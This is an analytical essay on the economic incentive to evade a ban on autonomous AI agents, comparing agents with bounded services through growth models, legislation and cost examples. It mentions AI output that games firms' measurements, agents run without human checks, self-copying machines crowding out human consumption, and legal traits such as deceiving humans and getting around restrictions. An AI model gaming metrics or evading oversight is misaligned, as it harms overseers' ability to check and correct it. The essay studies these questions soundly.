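# The economic value of autonomous AI agents as an incentive to evade a ban

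## What a ban on autonomous agents would forbid, and which value it would put out of reach

An autonomous AI agent is a computer system that pursues an open-ended goal over a long period, choosing its own intermediate steps and acting without anyone's approval. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns such systems, and one possible response is to ban them while permitting AI that performs defined tasks. A great deal of valuable AI would remain legal, but people would still be tempted to run agents in secret, because they would collect whatever agents earn beyond what the legal systems earn. How hard the ban would be to maintain depends heavily on the size of that surplus.

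A forecast of AI's total economic value would overstate the surplus from evading a ban on agents, because much of that value would survive the ban. An evader gains only the value gap, which is the difference in value between an agent and the best permitted service for the same purpose.

The idea that the permitted services could be very good comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who described a future of "comprehensive AI services" in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his account, people develop AI systems through research, and the systems then perform tasks, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. Drexler argues that with enough task-specific systems, the whole collection can do what a general agent could. The collection is comprehensive in that it includes the service of developing new services, so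 when no existing system meets a need, some services build one that does. AI research and development is itself a set of tasks, so services can automate that too, and the technology can improve faster and faster without any single system that rewrites itself.

In Drexler's services model, agents are one class of product among others, useful for some jobs but not needed to drive progress. Drexler did not propose banning them, so a world that allowed the services and outlawed the agents (a "services world") would be stricter than the one Drexler described. Drexler also expected strongly self-modifying agents to lose their usefulness even as they became easier to build. Good services reduce the reward for evading a ban, but they also provide most of the parts needed to build a banned agent.

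### One job at three levels of autonomy

Economic models often have only two categories, such as RAND's Tool World and Agent World. A ban on agents needs three. The purchasing department of a manufacturer that buys several thousand kinds of parts illustrates why.

With an *assistant*, a human buyer carries out or approves each step. The buyer asks which suppliers can deliver a certain bearing by March. The assistant lists them and drafts a request for quotes, which the buyer edits and sends. When the quotes arrive, the assistant compares them and the buyer picks one. The assistant then fills in the order, and the buyer signs it.

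With a *bounded service*, the buyer instead writes a brief asking for 20,000 bearings to a given specification, by March, from approved suppliers, for at most $60,000. The service contacts the suppliers, negotiates, checks certificates and places the order. It may take hundreds of steps that nobody looks at, but its resources and end point are fixed, and it does nothing further until somebody writes another brief.

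An *autonomous agent* gets a goal such as "keep the factory supplied at the lowest cost", with access to the firm's accounts and no end date. It might add a second supplier when the first starts delivering late, buy before prices rise, propose a cheaper bearing to the design office, or rent warehouse space. A manager reads a report on its work at the end of the quarter.

The same underlying AI model could do all three jobs. Moving up a level changes how broad the goal is, how long the system runs, and who decides the next task.

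An example with invented figures shows how much this matters to the estimate. Suppose one round of buying involves forty steps, and each takes the human buyer fifteen minutes when an assistant does the preparation. With a bounded service, the buyer spends half an hour on the brief and half an hour on a final check. With the agent, the buyer spends no time at all.

| | Buyer's time per round | Length of round if the AI's own work takes 10 hours | Length of round if it takes 6 minutes |
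|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 10 hours | 20 hours | 10.1 hours |
| Bounded service | 1 hour | 11 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Autonomous agent | none | 10 hours | 0.1 hours |

An agent saves the buyer ten hours compared with an assistant, but a service that would remain legal saves nine of those ten. Comparing agents with assistants would therefore overstate the labor saved by evading the ban by a factor of ten. The last two columns show that the agent's speed advantage over the service depends on how fast the AI is. With slow AI, the agent finishes a round only 10 percent faster than the service. With fast AI, it finishes eleven times faster, although it still saves only one hour. The value of that speed depends on the job. Ordering bearings an hour sooner adds nothing if they take six weeks to arrive, but in other markets an hour can matter a great deal.

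### The dispute over the size of the gap

The best-known argument for a large gap is in Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. One part of the argument is about people and the other is about intelligence.

People slow automated systems down. Gwern cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that as some steps of a process get faster, the remaining steps account for most of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make it more than twice as fast. People also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", where human players team up with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mainly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007 human errors, even misclicks, increasingly decided games, and the human contribution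 has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. Gwern adds that users themselves want autonomy, since a driver who asks for directions wants to be at the destination and would rather not drive. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

All of this counts strongly against assistants. It counts less against bounded services, because Gwern's "tool" is a system whose every action a person approves and executes, and a bounded service already works without most of that human involvement. On this argument, the remaining value gap comes from the time and errors of the people who write the briefs and check the results.

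The second, less familiar part of Gwern's case is that agents will also be *smarter* than tools, because thinking well is partly a matter of choosing actions, such as which parts of an input to examine closely, how long to compute, which data to learn from, and which experiment to run next. There are many examples in statistics. A trial that checks its results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed design would need, and an experiment that concentrates its measurements where uncertainty is greatest can beat an even split by 50 percent or more. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can match the tool by declining to act and do better when acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploring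 to outweigh the losses.

The same reasoning applies to agents and bounded services, so in principle the gap cannot be negative. But the proof does not establish its size, and it omits costs outside the software, such as supervision, insurance and the damage from a bad decision. Most of Gwern's examples would be legal in a services world. A service with a fixed budget can decide which documents to read, stop a trial early, or spend its computing time on the hard part of a problem. The purchasing service can request a second round of quotes if the first looks odd, but it cannot keep learning and exploring after its task ends, or decide that a different task would teach it more.

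Drexler comes close to the opposite conclusion, and titles one chapter "AGI agents offer no compelling value". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system with the full range of human abilities. He argues that AI systems provide value by providing services, and that a wide range of services calls for a wide range of specialized abilities. Pressure to perform well makes a system focus more on its task, and large problems such as engineering design break down into distinct subtasks, most of which look nothing like the work of an agent. Services can also keep learning after a task ends, because a developer can pool the experience of every copy and build it into the next version, spreading the cost over all the users. That answers much of Gwern's second argument, except where conditions change faster than new versions appear.

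Drexler also counts human oversight as a source of value, whereas Gwern counts it as a hindrance, and Drexler sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to machines. In the purchasing example, these might be whether to make the bearing in-house or drop a supplier the firm has used for twenty years. Such decisions come up a few times a year, so making one in a second instead of an afternoon gains the firm almost nothing, and a bad decision could cost it a great deal. An agent with authority over these decisions also needs supervision, which reduces the gain.

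Both authors were reasoning from principle, before companies used AI agents on any scale. More recent experience is suggestive but inconclusive. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, commenting on Anthropic's figures, expects no sudden jump even if the share reaches 100 percent. Narayanan argues that AI can do any task people understand well enough to specify, while people keep the work in between, which is hard to formalize but still essential. As a precedent, Narayanan cites software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they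 ship products only moderately faster.

The value gap is roughly that work in between. A bounded service can do whatever fits in a brief. An agent is worth more only to the extent that it can also do work nobody can put in a brief, such as noticing that a task needs doing, dropping one that no longer makes sense, or reconciling two departments that want different things. If AI can do this work well, an evader would be paid for removing the human bottleneck that Narayanan describes. If it cannot, the evader takes a large legal risk for a system that performs about as well as the legal one. Narayanan's evidence is consistent with either possibility, because it shows that this work holds companies back but gives little indication of whether an agent could do it.

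A middle position is that Drexler's picture is mostly right but probably won't last. On this view, intelligence is the hard part of AI and agency is the easy part, closer to writing a different instruction than to inventing a different machine. Human-level services could then arrive months or years, perhaps even a decade, before anyone gives such systems broad goals. But supervision gets harder with scale. The founder of a small restaurant chain can dictate every recipe. With thousands of employees, the founder has to delegate choices about hiring and quality, and an investor who owns shares in many companies mostly rewards whichever earns the highest profits. At each stage the organization gets a broader goal because the person at the top can't keep track of all the details. Owners of AI services would have the same reason to give their systems broader goals.

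High-frequency trading, one of Gwern's favorite cases, seems less decisive, because people and AI can work out the strategy together beforehand and then release a program that only reacts to patterns in numbers and has no open-ended goal. Chess seems to be stronger evidence against the services model, because a human partner improved the AI's play for roughly a decade and then made it worse. The middle position implies that the value gap starts small and widens as AI improves, as in the table above. If agency is the easy part, converting a legal service into an illegal agent would take very little work, so the size of the reward would matter even more.

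### Where the law draws the line

The value gap depends on the wording of the ban as well as on the technology. The more a permitted service may do alone, the less an evader gains. Suppose the manufacturer sets a timer that reads the stock levels every Monday and issues a standard brief to the purchasing service. Each run has a budget and an end, but the series keeps the factory supplied indefinitely, and only unusual decisions wait for a person. If the ban applies to each run separately, this arrangement is legal and an agent adds little to it. If the ban treats the timer and the service as one system, the firm has built an agent and must put a person back in charge of the weekly brief to comply. The stricter reading widens the gap by the cost of that person and of the delay. The looser reading makes evasion hardly worthwhile but permits something close to what the ban was meant to prevent.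 Drexler lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behavior among the matters that need further study.

No country has had to settle this wording, but US legislators have proposed a related ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It is not law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, as either a system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or one capable of planning and bringing about humanity's destruction or loss of power. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25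 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. A proposed treaty on training limits uses the same kind of threshold.

The bill comes closest to drawing a line between services and agents in its list of "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article that quotes the bill, explains that a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and any one of them makes a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even inside the company that built it. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to give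 "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

These five traits describe what a system can do, not how long it runs, how broad its goal is, or whether a person approves its steps. The bill would therefore permit some agents and forbid some services. A purchasing agent built on a modest model could run for years without displaying any of the five traits, while an automated research service of the kind central to Drexler's model would be illegal even if its owner tightly bounded each task. No one would need to evade such a law to make purchasing autonomous, but someone who evaded it to automate AI research might gain a great deal, because the best legal alternative would be much weaker than in a services world.

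The list may also cover models that already exist. The sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", and Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw what the leading laboratories already build. That is plausible but not certain, because "automate" could mean taking over the whole research process, and Anthropic's 26 percent is well short of that. If Reason is right, both assistants and agents built on those models would be illegal, and the gain from evasion would approach the full value of frontier AI.

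Sanders and Casar's early summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities. In a ban on agents, the same phrase would cover almost every capable service, if turning a service into an agent takes little more than a new instruction and a timer. Without the phrase, inspectors could find only legal services on an evader's computers until somebody switched the agent on.

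Other proposals address autonomy more directly. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, includes long-term autonomous operation in its definition of superintelligence, according to Congress Docket's summary. Narayanan wants regulators to focus on fully autonomous, closed-loop AI research, and considers it a more tractable target than computing thresholds or superintelligence. Casar has since called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. In a services world, the concern with closed loops would extend from AI research to every use of AI, including purchasing.

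The incentive to evade the ban starts with the value gap, which is how much more a banned agent would earn than the best legal alternative. An evader keeps only part of that gap, the private gain, because customers and rivals take the rest. The private gain limits the black-market price, meaning what an evader will pay for forbidden chips, running time or a stolen model. It also determines how much enforcement effort, through inspections, monitoring and penalties, would make evasion not worth the risk. Suppose a secret purchasing agent earned $10 million a year more than the best legal service, and its owner kept $3 million of that. The owner would pay at most $3 million a year for the means to run it, and enforcement would have to outweigh that $3 million rather than the full $10 million.

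## Growth models that compare assistants with agents

Economists have published many forecasts of what AI will add to output, but very few of what agents will add beyond other AI. Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) observes that economists have mostly treated AI as a tool that firms build into production. Sytsma's *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* (2025), a report for the American policy research organization RAND, came closest to estimating the added value of agents across an economy. It simulates the same economy twice, from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI systems can also replace workers and researchers, and can multiply. Both versions start with the same output, capital, population and technology, so any difference in 2045 comes from what AI is able to do.

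### The RAND model

The model has one equation for producing goods and services and another for producing ideas. In Tool World, output depends on capital, technology and human workers:

Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

Y is output, K is physical capital such as buildings and machines, A is the level of technology, and H is the number of human workers. The exponent α (alpha), which Sytsma sets at 0.35, is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Agent World has the same equation with one extra term:

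Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1 − α)

N is the number of AI agents, and ω (omega) is the amount of work one agent does compared with one person. If ω is 3, a million agents add as much labor as three million people. Most of the difference between the two worlds arises because the number of agents can grow as fast as investment allows, while the human population grows by only 0.5 to 0.7 percent a year.

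Technology improves through research:

yearly change in A = λ × R^β × A^φ

R is the research effort. Sytsma sets β (beta) to 1, so that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, and chooses λ (lambda) so that productivity initially grows by 0.9 percent a year. The exponent φ (phi) governs how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. Its value of 0.45 comes from research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that ideas are getting harder to find. With any value below 1, constant research effort yields shrinking percentage gains. Sytsma says a higher φ makes discoveries harder, which would fit an exponent of 1 − φ better than the printed equation, but at 0.45 the two versions behave similarly. In Agent World, φ also shifts by up to 0.03 in either direction as agents take over research, because they might get in one another's way or organize themselves better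 than people do.

In Tool World, human researchers do the research, each with an AI assistant that increases their output by 10 to 90 percent. In Agent World, human researchers and agents both do research. Each agent does at least as much research as one person and at most 10 or 20 times as much (the main text and the parameter table give different limits).

Agents need compute. The simulated economy spends a fixed share of its output on compute each year, and the price of compute falls by 15 percent a year. The number of agents is then

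N = χ × C

where C is the stock of compute and χ (chi) is the number of agents that one unit can run. The unit is a petaFLOP-day, the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a whole day. At the top of Sytsma's range for χ, an agent needs 100 of these units. At the bottom it needs 100,000.

From a "takeoff" year between 2026 and 2030, χ also rises as compute gets cheaper. This rise represents agents helping to build and improve more agents. The parameter η (eta) sets the strength of the effect. After twenty years of decline, the price of compute is about 4 percent of its 2025 level. Each unit of compute then runs about 26 times as many agents as at the start if η is 1, its highest value, but only 1.4 times as many if η is 0.1, its lowest.

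Sytsma grades every parameter by the strength of the evidence for it. The standard economic parameters, such as α, have a good basis, but those specific to AI do not.

| Parameter | Range | Sytsma's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Boost from an assistant to a human researcher | 10 to 90 percent | Weakly grounded |
| Share of output invested in compute | 0.3 to 10 percent | Weakly grounded |
| Work of one agent, in human workers (ω) | 1 to 10 | Highly speculative |
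| Research by one agent, in human researchers | 1 to 20 | Highly speculative |
| Agents per unit of compute (χ) | 0.00001 to 0.01 | Highly speculative |
| Takeoff year | 2026 to 2030 | Pure speculation |
| Effect of cheaper compute on χ (η) | 0.1 to 1 | Pure speculation |
| Shift in φ as agents take over research | −0.03 to 0.03 | Pure speculation |

Sytsma also tested which of these parameters best predict the difference in growth. The most important was χ, followed by the share of output invested in compute and the research productivity of agents. By Sytsma's own grading, there is no direct evidence for the value of χ.

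### What the simulations produced

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, with a different combination of values each time. The economy grew by 1.8 percent a year without AI and 2.0 percent with assistants. With agents it grew by 5.8 percent a year on average, and by 4.6 percent in the median run. On average, Agent World's output in 2045 was 3.55 times Tool World's.

A few extraordinary runs raise that average considerably. At the median growth rates, the economy with agents would end up only 1.65 times as large as the one with assistants (1.046^20 divided by 1.02^20). Even at the mean growth rates, it would be only 2.1 times as large. The average ratio is higher, at 3.55, because growth compounds, so an unusually fast run raises the average size far more than an unusually slow run lowers it. In some runs, Agent World became several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World. A single run in which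 it became 1,000 times larger would add 1.0 to the average ratio. The typical gain is therefore better represented by 1.65, although a small chance of an enormous gain could tempt some people to evade a ban.

In about 2 percent of the runs, Agent World grew more slowly than Tool World, by an average of 0.1 percentage points. Sytsma attributes this to inefficient agents with too little compute. The research equation may also contribute, because human researchers in Agent World lose the boost that assistants give them in Tool World. A real economy that permitted agents would also keep its assistants, so these runs are weak evidence that agents could have negative value.

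Growth was fastest in economies where agents made up at least 90 percent of all researchers. Sytsma gives three different figures for these economies' growth advantage by 2045: more than 15 percentage points a year in the introduction, 25 or more in the summary, and more than 30 in the discussion of the results. All three far exceed the marginal advantage of economies where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers. Growth also accelerated late. Even in the most automated economies, technological progress slowed until about 2040 as discoveries became harder, and recovered only when there were enough agents to make up for it.

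This timing helps explain a result that looks inconsistent with an economy 3.55 times larger. Sytsma calculated that Tool World would need only 10 to 23 percent more output over the whole period to be as desirable as Agent World. That additional output is worth 1.2 to 2.8 times the economy's output in 2025. The calculation uses present values with a discount rate of 8 percent, so a dollar of output in 2045 counts for about a fifth as much as a dollar in 2025.

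At the median growth rates, output in 2045 is 65 percent larger with agents than with assistants. Total output over the twenty years differs by only 34 percent, because the two economies start out equal and separate gradually. Discounting reduces this to about 26 percent, because the years with the largest gap count least. The figure falls further because most simulations take 10 to 15 years to show a visible gap, longer than steady growth rates would imply. Sytsma then adjusts for risk. The required addition is 23 percent for a planner who is slightly averse to risk and 10 percent for one who is highly averse, since a cautious planner gives little weight to a small chance of an enormous economy.

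These figures leave out everything after 2045. When Sytsma let the difference in growth continue beyond that year, the value of agents rose to between 2.4 and 7.7 times the economy's initial annual output. The adjustment for risk may also be wrong for an evader, who could keep the profits if things went well and leave much of the damage to others if they went badly.

Sytsma also estimated the value of reaching takeoff a year earlier. In the median run it was about 60 percent of 2025 output, again at a discount rate of 8 percent, and nine runs in ten fell between 20 and 380 percent. Only part of this value comes from agents, so it is not a direct measure of the incentive to rush. The calculation brings all output from takeoff onward a year earlier, including growth that would have happened without agents. For an economy that grows by a steady 2 percent, the same formula gives roughly 20 percent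 of a year's output, which leaves about 40 percent attributable to agents.

### From Tool World to a services world

Even if every parameter were right, these results would overstate the value gap in a services world, because Tool World is much stricter than a services world. In Tool World, no AI system completes any work by itself. A bounded service, such as the one that buys bearings, does complete work by itself, and in Sytsma's equations that work would count as AI labor, which exists only in Agent World.

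Tool World also assumes that assistants raise output only by helping researchers, who make up about half a percent of the population at the start. A better assistant for an accountant or a call-center worker has no direct effect on output there, although studies of individual tasks have measured such effects. This assumption helps explain why AI adds only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in Tool World.

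An example with invented figures shows how much bounded services could reduce the gain from agents. Suppose agents would add four workers' worth of labor for every human worker, making total labor five times the human workforce. With capital and technology unchanged, Sytsma's equation gives 2.8 times the output of people alone. Now suppose bounded services could add at most three workers' worth for every human worker, because people have limited time to write briefs and check results. Output would be 2.5 times that of people alone. Agents would then raise output by 16 percent over services, compared with 185 percent over people alone.

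The correction is much weaker when agents are extremely numerous. If agents made total labor 100 times as large as the human workforce, while services stayed at the same limit, they would raise output eightfold. Services would therefore close most of a moderate gap in output but only a small part of an enormous one, unless they could also take over most of the briefing and checking.

An evader would find the enormous gaps especially hard to reproduce in secret. Many of Sytsma's runs contain millions or billions of agents by 2045, and the fastest growth tends to require very heavy investment in compute, up to 10 percent of economic output. Nobody could hide an operation of that size. The exception is when χ is high, which means an agent needs very little compute, so each hidden chip earns more and the evader needs fewer of them.

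Sytsma also assumes that agents and people are perfect substitutes, which favors agents because enough of them can make up for any shortage of people. Sytsma acknowledges that this assumption ignores the cost of coordinating many agents, and that studies of current AI suggest people and AI complement each other. If agents still needed people for some tasks, the size of the human workforce would limit growth in Agent World as well, and the gap would shrink.

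The model also assumes that every agent works reliably for human ends, so nobody has to deal with accidents or shut down a system that has gone wrong. This inflates the value of agents to society, but not necessarily their value to an evader. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of automating work falls quickly, while the cost of checking the work falls much less because checking takes human time. Agents can soon do far more than people can afford to check. Firms then have a reason to run them unchecked, since they keep the profits while other people bear much of the risk. Some of the output is worthless because it satisfies the firm's measurements without doing what anyone wanted. A ban that forced people to check results would therefore cost society less than Sytsma's figures imply, but an evader could still profit by skipping the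 check.

Self-replication raises a similar problem. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. If nobody can reliably identify the machines that copy themselves too readily, those machines take over and human consumption falls to zero. Economic activity continues, but it consists only of AI producing more AI. Sytsma's comparison of total output treats all of an agent's production as a benefit to people, so it excludes this possibility.

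The RAND model also leaves out rival countries. It describes a single advanced economy, with no trade, no spread of technology across borders and no conflict. Including rivals could strengthen or weaken the incentive to evade a ban. A government might want agents for power over other countries as well as for their output. But if discoveries spread, other countries would benefit from them without running agents of their own.

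*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) simulates two rivals, China and the United States, with both AI that collaborates with people and AI that produces goods independently. Output grows far faster with independent AI than with traditional human labor, and China has a chance to catch up with the United States or partly overtake it. This is one of the few models to include both kinds of AI. However, its main comparison is between independent AI and human labor, so it shows AI's total contribution rather than how much autonomy adds beyond collaboration.

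### What forecasts of total value can reveal

Nearly all other forecasts concern AI as a whole, so they can set only a ceiling on the value gap.

The best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports his estimate that AI would raise US output by a total of 0.93 to 1.16 percent over ten years, or by 1.40 to 1.56 percent with a large investment boom. *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) cites his corresponding estimate for productivity, a gain of less than 0.53 percent over the decade. If these numbers applied to agents too, the gap between assistants and agents could not exceed about 1.5 percent of output. But 1 percent of US output is nearly $300 billion a year, so a single firm could earn a large reward even if the total gain were low.

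Acemoglu made this estimate in 2024, before companies used agents on any scale, and other economists disputed it even then. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of its empirical choices. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that Aghion and Bunel calculated AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, compared with Acemoglu's estimate of less than 0.1 points.

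Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could raise annual world output by almost $7 trillion over ten years. Totals like this from banks and consultancies do not measure the gap in value between agents and assistants, because they include everything that services a ban would still permit could deliver.

The survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* comes a little closer to a comparison, since it collected growth forecasts for different rates of AI progress. Its respondents included economists, employees of AI companies and people with a record of accurate forecasting. In every group, the median forecast was growth of 2.5 percent a year. In the survey's "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median economist predicted growth of 3.5 percent by 2050 in that scenario and 2 percent if progress is slow, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom,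 or the Bust, Many Expect*. AI experts predicted 5.3 percent in the rapid scenario. Economists gave that scenario a 14 percent chance, according to the organizers' summary of the survey. But the scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, not in what the law permits, and bounded services would also be much better in the rapid scenario.

Some models produce far higher growth because they assume that machines eventually do every task. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), the economy grows by about 2 percent a year under business as usual. If machines take over all work, which happens after 5 or 20 years depending on the scenario, growth eventually settles at 18 percent a year.

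The 18 percent growth rate depends more on assumptions about investment than on what AI can do. Once machines can do everything, more machines mean proportionally more output, and growth depends on how much people gain by investing. In Korinek and Suh's example, a unit of capital yields 0.5 units of output a year. Subtracting 0.1 for wear and 0.04 for people's impatience leaves 0.36. Dividing by 2, which reflects people's reluctance to let their consumption vary over time, gives 0.18. The 16-point difference from business as usual is the effect of full automation. It is a poor measure of the value gap, because a services world would also automate a great many tasks.

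Korinek and Suh also consider a society that slows automation or reserves certain jobs for people, such as priest and judge. Wages can then keep growing even when machines could do everything, but the society gives up a growing fraction of output by automating more slowly. This is closer to the value gap because it measures the output lost to a restriction. A ban on agents would restrict less, since it would mainly reserve for people the choice of what to do next.

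Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give about even odds that widespread automation will push growth above 30 percent a year before the end of the century. They think so much potential output would create powerful incentives to remove or get around any restriction. As a precedent, they cite England's attempts from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country. Smugglers defeated the bans, and England eventually repealed them.

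Such precedents are better evidence about a ban on AI in general than about a ban on agents. The English bans left foreign manufacturers with no legal way to import the machinery, but a firm in a services world could legally buy something close to an agent.

One of Erdil and Besiroglu's equations can nevertheless help to estimate the value gap. It describes an economy where machines do most tasks in almost unlimited quantities and people do the remaining share, f. Compared with an economy without automation, output is higher by a factor of

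f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ (rho) is a negative number that reflects how badly a shortage of one task holds up the others. If ρ is −1, which is within the range the authors consider plausible, the factor is simply 1/f². An economy in which people still do a tenth of the tasks would produce 100 times as much as before.

The value of f would differ between a world with agents and one with only services. Suppose people would still do 10 percent of tasks if agents were legal. If they would do 11 percent with only services, agents would raise output by 21 percent. If they would do 20 percent, agents would quadruple it. Limited computing power would make the real effects smaller. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. Still, if services can do nearly everything agents can, the gap in output can be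 small even when AI's total effect is enormous.

Jones and Tonetti reach more moderate forecasts because they see the remaining tasks as "weak links". Every task is essential, so the scarcest one limits total output. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, they expect overall growth to reach only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, their model produces infinite total income, but not until around 2060.

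Their study of the past shows something more like a gap. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines and workers kept improving at their historical rates, 87 percent of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. This estimate is preliminary, and they used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". A ban on agents would be milder than this hypothetical freeze, because services could keep taking over new tasks as long as someone could specify them.

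Other recent papers differ on how much weak links matter. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy that fully automates software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere. Growth becomes explosive within six years, and bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. A ban that kept people in charge of software research might then prevent an enormous amount of growth. Trammell and Korinek review models of AI that can do essentially all work, and find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. If services could run production, a services world might also grow very quickly, and the gap between it and a world with agents would be smaller.

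Weak links have two opposing effects on the incentive to evade a ban. First, they reduce or delay AI's total value. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the links. Second, weak links make more of that value depend on the last few tasks. Jones's examples of work that remains for people include deciding which hypothesis to test. If only agents can take over such decisions, a ban would block most of the acceleration, and the value gap would be a large share of AI's total value, though that value would arrive late. If bounded services can make these decisions, or if people can make them quickly enough, very little of the gain would require an agent.

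## Labor: what is saved by removing human review

If AI took over all the work it can do at a computer, employers could save at most what they now pay people to do that work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots or large language models, the technology behind chatbots and most AI agents, can perform about 80 percent of American job tasks, measured by working time. Robots can perform 34 percent, leaving 46 percent that only language models can perform. US output is about $30 trillion a year, and labor receives 65 percent of output in Sytsma's model. On those figures, 46 percent of labor income is about $9 trillion a year, which is a rough upper limit on the savings.

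The value gap is far smaller than that. A machine that can do a task may still cost more than a person. Anthropic found that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks but compete with people on cost in only 0.3 percent of all job tasks. Language models are much cheaper to run than robots, but somebody has to pay for their mistakes or pay a person to catch them. More importantly, a bounded service could legally do much of the same work as an agent. On a well-defined task, an agent mostly saves the time a person would spend briefing the service and reviewing its work.

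### The gap on a single task

Suppose a firm uses a bounded service, and an employee reviews every result before anyone relies on it. If the result is bad, a person does the task again. The expected cost of one task is

reviewed service = m + r + (1 − s) × H

where m is the machine cost, r is the cost of the review, s is the AI's success rate and H is the cost of the human redo. An agent that works without review saves r, but nobody catches its failures. If L is the loss from a failure that goes unnoticed, the expected cost is

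unreviewed agent = m + (1 − s) × L

Subtracting the agent's cost from the service's gives the value gap:

value gap = r − (1 − s) × (L − H)

Both systems can run on the same model, so the machine cost doesn't affect the comparison. The agent saves the reviewer's time on every task, but each failure costs the firm L instead of H.

Say the machine cost is $10, a review costs $50, a redo costs $400 and an unnoticed failure costs $2,000.

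| Success rate | Reviewed service | Unreviewed agent | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100 | $210 | −$110 |
| 95% | $80 | $110 | −$30 |
| 97% | $72 | $70 | $2 |
| 99% | $64 | $30 | $34 |
| 99.9% | $60.40 | $12 | $48.40 |

At 90 percent reliability, the agent costs more than twice as much as the service, so a firm would have no reason to run one even if it were legal. The agent becomes cheaper, which gives the firm an incentive to use it, once it fails on fewer than about 1 task in 32. At 99 percent, it saves $34 per task. The saving levels off as reliability improves further, because it can never exceed the $50 cost of the review.

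A person working without AI would do the task for $400. At 99 percent reliability, the agent saves $370 of that and the legal service saves $336. The $34 gap is only 9 percent of what the agent appears to save. If all the work in the $9 trillion ceiling had the same proportions, the gap would be about $760 billion a year. But this assumes that AI is 99 percent reliable at all of that work, and the best tests show that it is not.

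### How reliable current systems are

The hardest of these tests, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), uses 240 whole freelance projects that professionals had already completed, in fields including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agree more than 94 percent of the time. At first, the best AI system succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects.

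The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate by July 2026 was 15.8 percent, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The next-best model reached 8.3 percent. The center, a research nonprofit, runs the test with the company Scale AI. Each system had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI reviewed the work and sent it back for improvement until it approved the result or the budget ran out.

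Rates like these are too low to make even a reviewed service attractive across the whole range of projects. The center allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. A 15.8 percent chance of completing a project is worth about $100 for the average project and about $32 for the typical $200 one. Many runs cost less than the cap, and a firm could pick the kinds of work that AI does well. Still, an agent that took on all these projects without review would send unacceptable work to about five clients out of six. Anthropic has since released stronger models, but the success rate would have to rise from 15.8 percent to 97 percent before the agent in the example starts to pay.

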